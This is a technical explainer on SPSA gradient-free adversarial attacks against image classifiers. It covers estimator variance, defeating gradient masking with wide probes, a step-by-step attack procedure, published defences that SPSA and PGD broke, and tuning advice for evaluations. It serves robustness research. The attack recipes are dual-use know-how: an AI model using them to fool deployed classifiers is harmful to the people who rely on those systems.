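The product $v_j v_i$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each term in the sum averages to zero. The expected estimate is the true derivative plus an error proportional to δ², so halving the probe size δ divides the error by about four. This error comes only from changes in the loss's curvature, so it is exactly zero for a quadratic loss, whose curvature is constant, however strong.

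The error has more parts than it does for coordinate-by-coordinate differences. If we carry the expansion one term further and average over $v$, it comes to

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\frac{\partial^3 J}{\partial x_i^3} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial^3 J}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j^2}.$$

One-at-a-time differences have only the first term. SPSA adds the sum because it moves every other coordinate during the same measurement. Changing each of $D = 3{,}072$ values by δ moves the input a straight-line distance of $\delta\sqrt{D}$, or about 55δ, so a probe that changes each pixel only slightly can still move the input a considerable distance.

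Subtracting the two loss values cancels $J(x)$, which would otherwise add a large random error to the estimate. *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (Spall, 1997) studies an estimator that uses only $J(x + \delta v)/(\delta v_i)$. It is also right on average, but $J(x)$ no longer cancels. With a margin of 1.8 and a probe size of 0.01, it adds a random +180 or −180 to every coordinate. The derivatives themselves would average only about 0.02 in size if the loss on a CIFAR-10 image were linear and an attacker needed the full budget of 8/255 to bring that margin to zero. Spall concluded that the two-measurement form is better for most problems, and he saw the one-measurement form diverge from some starting points where the other converged. *Global Convergence and Acceleration for Single Observation Gradient Free Optimization* (Lauand and Meyn, 2025)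 calls the one-measurement form the most attractive option in many cases, but an evaluator who can run the model at will has little reason to use it.

### What the saving costs

Estimates that are right on average are of little use if they vary widely. If we ignore the δ² error, a single estimate is $(g^\top v)\,v$. Every $v$ has squared length $D$, and the average of $(g^\top v)^2$ is $\|g\|^2$, so the average squared length of the estimate is $D\|g\|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of its mean gives a total variance of $(D-1)\|g\|^2$. In the example above, $\|g\|^2$ is 14 and $D$ is 3, so the total variance is 28, as shown in the last row of the table.

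Averaging $n$ independent directions, where $n$ is the sample count, divides the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{D-1}{n}\,\|g\|^2.$$

For an attack, the direction of the estimate matters more than its length. The averaged estimate consists of the true gradient plus noise that is nearly at right angles to it, so the cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient is typically about

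$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (D-1)/n}}.$$

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect direction, and 0 one that is no use at all.

| Sample count $n$ | Evaluations per step | Cosine, $D$ = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | Cosine, $D$ = 150,528 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions in their main experiments. With that many, the estimate is about 32 degrees from the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and 77 degrees for an ImageNet photograph. If all the derivatives are about the same size, 128 directions give the correct sign of the derivative for 58% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, and 8,192 give it for 95%. For ImageNet, the figures are 51% and 59%.

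A direction that is only slightly better than chance can still lower the loss, because the attack takes many steps and draws new directions each time. But the table shows that a failed attack using few samples on large images is weak evidence that a defence is robust. It also explains why Bhagoji and colleagues found that a single step of SPSA does not reliably produce adversarial examples.

Spall says that in most practical problems SPSA needs about as many steps as one-at-a-time differences to reach the same accuracy, so it takes fewer measurements in total by a factor of $D$. This seems to contradict the points above. He simulated a wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights, and after the first few steps the two methods performed about equally well. Over 80 steps, SPSA took 160 measurements, compared with 65,920 for one-at-a-time differences.

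The two results are consistent because Spall's applies to long runs with noisy measurements. Close to a minimum, the gradient shrinks and so does the variance derived above, leaving measurement noise, which affects both methods equally. An attack on a deterministic model has no measurement noise, stops after perhaps a hundred steps and spends most of them where the gradient is still large, so it doesn't get the full $D$-fold saving.

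For a smooth loss, SPSA can be a worse choice than one-at-a-time differences. With $n = D$, both take $2D$ evaluations, but one-at-a-time differences return the gradient almost exactly, while SPSA's estimate has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. Bhagoji and colleagues found that one-at-a-time differences were more successful than SPSA, and with smaller perturbations. SPSA's advantage is that the evaluator can choose any $n$, including one far below $D$.

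### How a finite probe gets past masking

So far the probe size has appeared only as a source of error. When a defence masks its gradients, the same error becomes useful. For a differentiable loss in one dimension,

$$\frac{J(x+\delta) - J(x-\delta)}{2\delta} = \frac{1}{2\delta}\int_{x-\delta}^{x+\delta} J'(s)\,ds,$$

so the probe measures the average slope over an interval of width 2δ. Anything that the loss does on a much smaller scale largely cancels out.

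The first example is a staircase that rises by 0.1 at every tenth, like the thermometer encoding of the previous section. Its height at $x$ is $x$ rounded down to one decimal place. The staircase as a whole climbs with slope 1, but its derivative is as useless to PGD as the encoding's. At $x = 0.66$, a probe of 0.01 fails too, because the heights at 0.65 and 0.67 are both 0.6. A probe of 0.1 compares the heights at 0.56 and 0.76, which are 0.5 and 0.7. The difference of 0.2 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 1.

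The two measurements are 2δ apart. If that distance exceeds the width of a step, at least one jump lies between them and the estimate always has the right sign. With δ = 0.08, for example, the estimate is either 0.625 or 1.25, depending on where $x$ lies. With δ = 0.01, it is zero at 80% of positions and 5 at the rest. These estimates still average to the correct slope of 1, but an attacker at any one position gets only 0 or 5.

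In an image, the small probe would therefore work for only some pixels. If a pixel value stays on the same step at both ends of the probe, it has no effect on the difference, so its gradient estimate is pure noise. With ten levels and a probe of 0.01, this happens to about 80% of the values.

Masking can also leave a gradient that is large but misleading. Take the loss

$$J(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

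The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ looks like a straight line on a graph, because the sine ripple never moves it by more than 0.01. Its derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. The derivative is negative wherever the cosine is below −0.1, which is about 47% of all points, so an attacker who follows its sign moves the wrong way almost half the time. The ripple also creates a local minimum every 0.0063, so a budget of 8/255 in each direction contains about ten of them.

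For the finite probe, the difference between the two measurements is

$$J(x+\delta) - J(x-\delta) = 2\delta + 0.02\cos(1000x)\sin(1000\delta).$$

The ripple changes the difference by at most 0.02 in either direction. With δ = 0.05 the first term is 0.1, so the difference is positive at every point, and the estimated slope lies between 0.94 and 1.06. Any δ above 0.01 gives the correct sign at every point.

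Uesato and colleagues say that SPSA may reach better minima than an attack that uses exact gradients when the loss has high-frequency oscillations. A probe narrower than the steps or ripples in the loss still has most of the exact gradient's problems, while one that is much too wide averages away the real shape of the loss along with the ripples. A probe of any width is no help if the loss is flat across that whole width.

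### The complete attack

SPSA supplies only the gradient, and the rest of the attack resembles PGD. Uesato and colleagues run the attack as follows on an image $x_0$ with correct class $y$.

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around $x_0$, and bring every pixel value back into the valid range.
2. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each with $D$ components of +1 or −1.
3. Run the defended model on $x_t + \delta v_k$ and $x_t - \delta v_k$ for every direction, and compute the margin loss for all $2n$ outputs.
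4. Average the $n$ estimates:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{J(x_t + \delta v_k) - J(x_t - \delta v_k)}{2\delta}\, v_k.$$

5. Pass $\hat g$ to Adam in place of the gradient, and take a step that lowers the loss.
6. Project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range, which gives $x_{t+1}$.
7. Stop if the margin is below −5 or the maximum number of steps is reached. Otherwise return to step 2.

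The random start guards against the kind of poor local minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had found close to the original image in models trained on single-step attacks. The projection applies only to $x_t$, so a probe may exceed the budget. This is allowed because the attacker uses the probes only to choose the next step and submits only the final image as an adversarial example. However, a probe much larger than the budget mostly measures the loss at images the attacker may not submit.

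The attack needs the margin, which an evaluator with full access can compute from the scores. Someone with only the softmax probabilities can recover it because, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, the logarithms of the probabilities equal the scores up to a constant, which cancels in the subtraction. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the most likely other class 0.10, the margin is ln 7, or about 1.95. This fails if the computer rounds the smaller probability to zero, as happened with the ballot classifiers, so the scores are safer to use.

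Uesato and colleagues average many directions per step because a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel and because they saw faster convergence. Adam also averages the estimates across steps. In its usual setting, the newest estimate gets a weight of 0.1, and each older one loses a tenth of its weight at every step. If the gradient changes slowly, this running average eventually becomes as accurate as a plain average of 19 estimates. For ImageNet with 128 directions, that would raise the cosine from 0.03 to about 0.13. An attack that moves quickly through a curved region gains less, because the older estimates were made at points where the gradient was different.

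The threshold of −5 is stricter than necessary, since any negative margin is a misclassification. Reaching it takes more steps, but the extra margin allows for the small changes caused by rounding pixel values to whole numbers when saving the image.

Uesato and colleagues released their SPSA code in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists four parameters for the attack: the budget ε, the number of steps, the learning rate and the probe size. It omits the sample count, even though that determines how good the gradient estimate is. Anyone who reports an SPSA result should state the sample count as well.

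### NES and ZOO

Two other estimators often appear in papers that test defences without gradients. Natural evolution strategies (NES), in the form that Ilyas and colleagues used for attacks, draws each direction $u$ from a Gaussian distribution and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{J(x + \sigma u_k) - J(x - \sigma u_k)}{2\sigma}\, u_k,$$

where σ is the probe size. This is the SPSA formula with different random numbers. Spall's objection to Gaussian directions does not apply, because NES multiplies by $u$ instead of dividing by it, and a component near zero does no harm.

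SPSA and NES, which uses Gaussian directions, are almost equally accurate. The total variance is $(D-1)\|g\|^2/n$ for SPSA and $(D+1)\|g\|^2/n$ for NES. For a CIFAR-10 image, $D-1$ is 3,071 and $D+1$ is 3,073. Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in their trials, and consider the choice of gradient-free optimiser relatively unimportant. Bhagoji and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

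*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), which attacks systems that rank search results, reports that SPSA did better than NES in some difficult cases. The paper's conjectured explanation is that SPSA's perturbations are larger, which helps the search leave local optima. But if SPSA's probe size δ equals NES's probe size σ, the perturbations have the same typical length, $\delta\sqrt{D}$. The explanation can hold only if the two attacks used different probe sizes, in which case the advantage comes from that setting rather than from SPSA itself.

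Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which Chen and colleagues proposed, goes back to estimating derivatives by finite differences, one coordinate at a time. In each iteration it estimates the derivatives for a selection of coordinates and updates only those, with a separate Adam step for each. The estimates are nearly exact, but they give no information about the other coordinates.

Suppose an attacker spends 256 evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image, all derivatives are about the same size, and each update moves a value by the same fixed amount. ZOO measures 128 values and moves all of them the right way. SPSA moves all 3,072 values, 58% of them the right way and 42% the wrong way, which has the same net effect as moving about 500 values the right way, or about four times as many as ZOO. On an ImageNet photograph, SPSA's advantage by the same calculation is a factor of about 27. Consistent with this,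 Uesato and colleagues found that ZOO fell far behind SPSA and NES on ImageNet for the same amount of computation, although they ran ZOO without two refinements that its designers had added for large images.

ZOO's measurements also differ from SPSA's on a masked loss because each ZOO probe changes only one pixel value, which barely changes the loss. A defence that rounds its outputs or adds noise to them can hide such a small change more easily than the change SPSA causes by moving every value at once.

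### Does SPSA find the global minimum?

Uesato and colleagues cite Maryak and Chin (2001), whose *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* proves that SPSA converges in probability to the set of global minima. This means that as the number of steps grows, the chance of being more than any given distance from that set falls to zero. If this held for attacks, a long enough run of SPSA would measure the true adversarial risk, and a defence's obscurity to SPSA would be zero.

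The proof uses the idea that repeated random pushes can move a search out of a local minimum. Other methods add random noise to each step for this purpose and gradually reduce it. Maryak and Chin show that the error in SPSA's own gradient estimates can have the same effect.

Maryak and Chin make twelve demanding assumptions. The loss must have three continuous derivatives, with the third ones bounded, and must grow without limit far from the origin. The step size and the probe size must both shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the search can still travel any distance. Further conditions concern the long-run behaviour of the noise and the paths between minima, and Maryak and Chin admit these are harder to check than those for the version with added noise. The journal version, *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (2008), keeps the same structure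 and calls the most technical of the assumptions reasonable.

Uesato and colleagues say that the theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly in their setting, but not where they fail. The margin loss has a kink wherever two rival classes tie, and most image classifiers contain units that add many more. A defence that quantises its input also introduces jumps. The attack keeps its probe size fixed, confines the search to a small box and stops after at most 100 steps, whereas the theorem describes an unlimited run and gives no bound on the number of steps needed. Averaging 8,192 directions also removes most of the random error that the proof relies on for escaping local minima.

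The requirement that the probe shrink to zero is a particular problem on the staircase, because SPSA succeeds there only while its probe is wide enough to reach the next step. If the probe kept shrinking, SPSA would eventually get the same zero slope as PGD.

The wide probe probably also explains the result of Maryak and Chin's own experiment. They minimised the two-dimensional Griewank function, a broad bowl with thousands of local minima created by cosine ripples. SPSA found the global minimum in all 50 runs with 3,000 evaluations each, while a published genetic algorithm had succeeded in 66% of its runs with 9,000. Their probe size started at 10 and, by their formula, was still about 4.8 at the end, so the two measurements were always at least 9.5 apart in each coordinate. The ripples repeat every 6.3 units along one axis and every 8.9 along the other, so the probe was wide enough to average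 out most of the ripples, as it was with the one-dimensional ripple.

Uesato and colleagues conclude from the theorem only that exact gradients and finite probes differ in kind, and the staircase and ripple examples show this without the theorem. For a real defence, nobody knows in advance how wide the steps or ripples are, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given probe gets past them.

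## What SPSA revealed about the first defences it was tried on

Uesato and colleagues tested five defences and one detector of adversarial examples, all from 2017 papers. For each one, they first asked whether the original test would have found adversarial examples if there were any. They expected that it would not have, except in the case of adversarial training, which they included as a contrast.

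They then repeated the kind of attack that each defence's designers had used, and followed it with an attack on the complete defended system. For several defences, this second attack used ordinary gradient descent instead of SPSA, and that was enough once it had the right target.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Second attack | Accuracy under the second attack |
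|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | Gradient descent on the expected loss | about 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The budgets are on the 0–255 scale. Each result comes from 1,000 random test images, except for PixelDefend, which Uesato and colleagues had the resources to test on only 100. The starting figures differ somewhat from the published ones because the team tested all the defences under common conditions. The team picked the defences to illustrate particular weaknesses, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of published defences would fail.

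### JPEG compression

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image before classifying it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five ways of doing this in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, including JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. JPEG rounds away fine detail to save space, which may also remove a faint adversarial perturbation. Guo and colleagues wanted a transformation that was non-differentiable, and ideally random too, because attackers would struggle to follow gradients through it.

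Their attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not that a defence was in place, so the attack was in effect a transfer attack from the undefended classifier. Such an attack can fail even when other perturbations of the same size would survive the compression. Uesato and colleagues add that a designer can easily make a classifier non-differentiable without making it more robust. For example, a classifier that outputs a hard decision instead of probabilities has no useful gradient, but exactly the same images fool it.

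The replication used PGD to craft images that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy on these images was 15% with compression and 0% without it. SPSA, run against the compression and classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0%.

The JPEG result is a clear demonstration, but JPEG was one of the weaker transformations in the original paper. Uesato and colleagues only argued that the stronger ones had the same flaw. Athalye and colleagues broke the strongest, using approximate gradients.

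### PixelDefend

PixelDefend is the most interesting case because its designers had tried to attack the whole system and failed. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that adversarial examples are improbable images, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. To measure how probable an image is, they used a PixelCNN, a network that processes the image value by value and gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values of the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the probability of the whole image.

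The defence uses these predictions to make an image more probable. It goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable value within 16 of the original. An unmodified classifier then labels the purified image.

In most of their tests, Song and colleagues attacked the classifier without the purification step, then purified the resulting images. At a budget of 8, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 0% to 46% for a ResNet and from 0% to 61% for a VGG network. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained on FGSM images gave an accuracy of up to 70%.

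Song and colleagues also ran an iterative gradient attack on the complete system, with the purification loop written out as one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned images identical to the originals. Producing 100 of these images took about ten hours on one graphics card. They counted the failure as evidence that adversarial examples for the full system are hard to find. But testing on unchanged images measures only ordinary accuracy. To their credit, they described the failure in detail and invited others to try.

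SPSA doesn't need a gradient through the purifier's loop, so Uesato and colleagues could run it on the purifier and classifier together. Accuracy fell from 75% to about 10%.

The 10% result comes from 100 images, so it is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Uesato and colleagues also reimplemented the purifier, and they acknowledge that exact values may differ between implementations. Song and colleagues had adjusted images one value at a time because they found that gradient-based optimisation usually made images less probable. Uesato and colleagues got gradient descent to work by using a version of PixelCNN with a continuous output, and they purified images this way because it avoids a separate run of the network for every value. Their starting accuracy of 75% is higher than the 46% to 70% that Song and colleagues reported for FGSM at the same budget, so the size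 of the fall depends on which baseline we use.

The defence's slowness also casts doubt on the remaining 10%. Song and colleagues' purifier processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. SPSA with 8,192 directions makes 16,384 evaluations per step, which would take about 76 minutes at that speed, so a full run of 100 steps would take more than five days for a single image. Many attacks finish within ten steps, but the hardest images need the longest runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore call the slowness itself a form of obscurity, since a search using more computation might have found more adversarial examples.

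At about the same time, Athalye and colleagues reached almost the same figure, 9% under essentially the same budget, by using BPDA to approximate the gradient. Each BPDA step needs one purification instead of thousands, and they evaluated all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Athalye and colleagues also implemented the purifier differently from Uesato and colleagues, converting the PixelCNN's continuous output back into 256 separate probabilities, as the original value-by-value procedure requires. Since two versions of the purifier failed under two unrelated attacks, a mistake in one reimplementation is unlikely to explain the collapse. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to a network adversarially trained with PGD made it no more robust than the training alone.

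They report that BPDA should approximate the purifier only when computing the gradient. If the attacker also uses the approximation when running the model, the attack on PixelDefend is completely ineffective. This explains why the original tests had looked so good. When the approximation is simply "the output equals the input", using it to run the model means attacking the classifier without the purifier, which is what most of Song and colleagues' tests had done.

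### Failures that ordinary gradients could expose

The two highest-scoring defences in a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, also failed. Attackers in that contest had no access to the defended models and did not know which defence they faced.

The winner was the high-level guided denoiser of Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. It uses a neural network to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts that noise before classification. Liao and colleagues first trained the denoiser to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel. The images looked cleaner, but accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the small remaining errors grew as they passed through the classifier's layers. They then trained the denoiser so that the classifier's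 later layers would produce the same outputs for the denoised image as for the clean image, which worked much better.

Liao and colleagues called one of their test sets "white-box", but they made its images by attacking the classifier without the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term for these attacks. When Uesato and colleagues repeated such a test, the defended model kept 75% accuracy, close to what it would score on clean images.

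The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so it and the classifier form one larger network with usable gradients, and gradient masking played no part in this result. The evaluator only had to include the denoiser in the attack for PGD to reduce accuracy to zero. SPSA would probably have exposed the weakness too, but with much more computation.

The finding also holds for the designers' own code and trained models, not just a reimplementation. Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked these in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using unmodified PGD with a budget of 4/255. The attack again reduced accuracy to 0%, and could make the system give any label they chose.

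Liao and colleagues chose their test because they considered white-box attacks less likely in practice and robustness to black-box attacks more desirable. Uesato and colleagues accept that the denoiser was progress against attackers without access to the model. Athalye and Carlini, however, point out that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place, and say that in their experience schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

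Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took second place among 107 teams with the defence from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which resizes and pads each image at random. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the random layers, one who assumed a single fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and one who attacked a fixed group of patterns together. The first attacker, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, fooled an undefended Inception-v3 network on every image, but the same network with the random layers kept 96.9% accuracy.

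Uesato and colleagues replicated the group attack with 21 patterns, which left the defence with 36% accuracy. They then minimised the expected loss, as Athalye and colleagues did, by drawing a new random pattern at every step. This reduced accuracy to about 1%.

That result applies only to the random layers. The contest entry combined them with an adversarially trained network, whereas Uesato and colleagues tested each idea separately. They argued that combining defences would not affect their main point that the original tests had left a large gap between measured and true risk.

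The third defence to fail was a detector, also from Song and colleagues' work. It flags any image to which a PixelCNN assigns too low a probability, as the model does for most adversarial images. The usual scale is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the image's probability divided by the number of values in the image, so a higher number means a less probable image. The CIFAR-10 test images average 3.02. With a threshold of 4.68, the detector wrongly flagged 1% of natural images and caught 99.7% of adversarial images that PGD had crafted without taking the detector into account.

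Uesato and colleagues then included the detector in the attacker's objective. They used PGD to minimise

$$J(x) + \lambda\, l_{\text{CNN}}(x),$$

where $J$ is the margin loss, $l_{\text{CNN}}$ is the negative logarithm of the image's probability under the PixelCNN, and λ sets the balance between them. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the resulting images. The PixelCNN even gave them higher probabilities than the natural images they came from.

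This undermines another of Song and colleagues' arguments for PixelDefend, that an attacker would struggle to fool the PixelCNN and the classifier together because the two networks had been trained separately. Optimising the combined objective fooled both without a gradient-free attack, because the PixelCNN runs only once as a detector and has a usable gradient. The gradient becomes a problem only when PixelDefend runs the PixelCNN in a long purification loop.

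### Adversarial training as the contrasting case

SPSA would be a poor test of robustness if it broke every model. Uesato and colleagues therefore ran it on a network they had trained on adversarial examples generated with PGD, using Mądry and colleagues' method. In Mądry and colleagues' paper, such a network kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Uesato and colleagues saw no component in this defence that would spoil the gradient. But a network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as Tramèr and colleagues had shown for training on single-step attacks. PGD training might produce a subtler form of this masking, in which case SPSA could find adversarial examples that PGD missed.

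The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

On 1,000 images, these percentages correspond to roughly the following counts.

| | PGD succeeded | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA succeeded | 488 | 2 |
| SPSA failed | 42 | 468 |

Combining the attacks image by image lowers the bound on robust accuracy only from 47.0% to 46.8%. SPSA had removed all of JPEG compression's apparent robustness.

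SPSA could come much closer than the other attack to fooling the model without succeeding, and success rates would not show this. Uesato and colleagues therefore compared the final margins that the two attacks reached on each image. The margins were similar for almost all images, and SPSA rarely found a much stronger perturbation.

They took this as evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack on differentiable image classifiers, but called their own result "far from conclusive". They also cited the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues had obtained from many random restarts, and work on small neural networks in which PGD had come close to the true worst case.

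That caution was right, because SPSA failed on about 42 images for which PGD had already found an adversarial example, or 8% of the images known to be vulnerable. Its failure on the other 468 is therefore weak evidence that they have no adversarial examples. The two attacks also shared a loss function, an optimiser and a random starting procedure, so a weakness in any of these could have affected both. The result is also limited to one network on one data set.

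Uesato and colleagues conclude that a designer who makes a model non-differentiable gives up adversarial training, the one method in their study that seemed to improve true robustness. Adversarial training needs a fast attack because it generates new adversarial examples at every training step. SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, so training against it would not be viable.

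### How adversarial training has stood up since

Eight years later, adversarially trained networks still lead the field. In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists it first. The 73.71% is only roughly comparable with the 47% of 2018, because the attacks differ and the newer network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. But adversarial training, unlike the other defences in the study, has held up against years of stronger attacks.

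Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 98 robust models on the same leaderboard and found a mean accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack, far below the leading figure. The 41 models that he could compare directly with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture were also less accurate on clean images, by 7.92 percentage points on average.

The second-place network shows that the old problem persists. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent improvement of 1.57 points over the original network's 73.71%, and Bunzel, who relies on AutoAttack alone, names it the most robust model. When the attacker uses BPDA to get a better gradient through MeanSparse, accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. AutoAttack includes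 a gradient-free attack, Square Attack, which did not reveal the difference.

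## Setting up an SPSA attack that is strong enough to count

A gradient-free attack can miss a weakness, as Square Attack did with MeanSparse, and poor settings make this much more likely. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on an undefended ResNet-50. With 256 samples per step and up to 300 steps, the network still classified 29% of ImageNet images correctly, and an evaluator who stopped there would have taken this as its robust accuracy. With 8,192 samples per step, it classified none correctly.

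For their main experiments, they used a probe size of 0.01, an Adam learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 8,192 and at most 100 steps. They chose these values to find adversarial examples reliably rather than to save queries. These settings are a sensible starting point but easy to copy wrongly, because the paper doesn't make clear which pixel scale they refer to or what the batch size counts.

### The attacked function and its units

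Before choosing the attack's settings, the evaluator should wrap the complete defence in one function that takes raw pixel values and returns class scores. The function should include every operation the defence applies to an image, such as resizing, compression, purification and rounding, and any rule that combines several predictions. If a detector can reject the image, the loss must include its output, as in the attack on the PixelCNN detector. Leaving out a component turns the test into a transfer attack. The evaluator can catch this mistake by saving the final images, running them through the defence as a user would, and checking whether the accuracy is higher than the attack recorded.

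The function should also include normalisation. Many classifiers take pixel values that have been centred and divided by their standard deviation, which is often about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attack perturbs the normalised values, a probe of 0.01 changes a pixel by only about 0.0025, and an intended budget of 8/255 becomes about 2/255.

The 2018 settings are ambiguous in the same way. Uesato and colleagues write their budgets on the 0–255 scale and clip their random starting points to that range, so a reader might assume that the probe size and learning rate use it too. The SPSA class in CleverHans 2.1.0 can't be used to check this, because it takes the budget, probe size and learning rate as plain numbers in whatever units the input has.

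The settings almost certainly refer to pixel values on the 0–1 scale or something close to it, and the probe sizes and learning rates below use that scale. Adam moves a pixel by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. On the 0–255 scale, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would move a pixel by only about 1 when the budget is 8, yet many of the attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. On the 0–1 scale, a step of 0.01 moves a pixel by 2.55 of the 255 levels, so four steps are enough to get from the original value to the edge of the budget.

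### The loss

SPSA attacks usually use the margin loss, computed from the raw scores (logits). Uesato and colleagues prefer it to cross-entropy because logits behave more linearly than probabilities and so are easier to optimise.

When the loss is computed from probabilities, SPSA's gradient estimate can also be zero because the softmax saturates, as it did in the ballot study. Suppose one probe lowers a ballot image's margin from 97.8 to 95.8 and the opposite probe raises it to 99.8. The margin loss differs by 4 between the two points, but the computed cross-entropy is zero at both, so the gradient estimate is zero. This happens for any margin above about 17, or above about 10 if an interface rounds probabilities to four decimal places. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the estimate is zero in every direction.

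A simple check is to record the share of probe pairs whose two losses are exactly equal. This share should be close to zero in a working attack. A high share means that the outputs are saturated or rounded, or that the probe is too small to change the input after quantisation.

The raw-score margin is still the wrong objective for some defences, such as those with dummy classes. For these defences, the evaluator needs a loss that is negative exactly when the defence fails.

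### Probe size

The right probe size depends on the defence, since a loss with steps or ripples needs a wider probe than a smooth one.

Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, measured how much the choice matters on undefended models. He attacked 1,000 ImageNet-like images with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to a million queries each. Each attack had to produce the label with the lowest predicted probability, which is harder than producing any wrong label. He compared the usual two-sided estimate with a one-sided version, which subtracts the loss at the current point from the loss at a single probe.

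| Probe size | Two-sided success | Two-sided median queries | One-sided success | One-sided median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

The two-sided attack succeeded on every image at all three probe sizes, and it needed the fewest queries with the largest probe. The one-sided attack failed on nine images in ten with a probe of 0.01, probably because the second-derivative term no longer cancels, so the curvature of the loss adds noise that grows with the probe size. With a probe of 0.0001, the one-sided attack needed the fewest queries of all, but a probe that small would be a poor choice against masked gradients. An evaluator who writes the attack from scratch should therefore use two-sided differences.

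Hayes's result doesn't carry over to a defence with a jagged loss. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value to one of the usual 256 levels. A probe of 0.001 is a quarter of a level, so if the current image already has whole-number levels, both probes round back to it and every difference in loss is zero. A probe of 0.01 moves each value by about three levels after rounding. Coarser rounding needs a larger probe.

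The perturbation budget is a reasonable starting point for choosing the probe size. The 2018 probe of 0.01 was slightly larger than the ImageNet budget of 2/255 (about 0.008), and SPSA still reduced the accuracy of JPEG compression to 0%. The evaluator can try sizes about three times apart, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, on a few dozen images and keep the one that reaches the lowest margins. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* reports a similar search over five sizes from 1/255 to 5/255, which led to 2/255 for both the probe and the learning rate. That range would be too narrow for a defence with coarse steps.

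If the probe is too small, many of the loss differences will be zero. A probe that is too large is harder to spot, because the gradient estimates may still agree well with one another. But the loss doesn't fall when the attack follows them, even in small steps, because they reflect a slope that doesn't apply near the current image.

### Sample count

Uesato and colleagues measured how much the sample count matters by attacking the undefended ResNet-50 on 100 random ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 75%.

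| Batch size | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under NES | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image, while ZOO had barely begun to work at 256.

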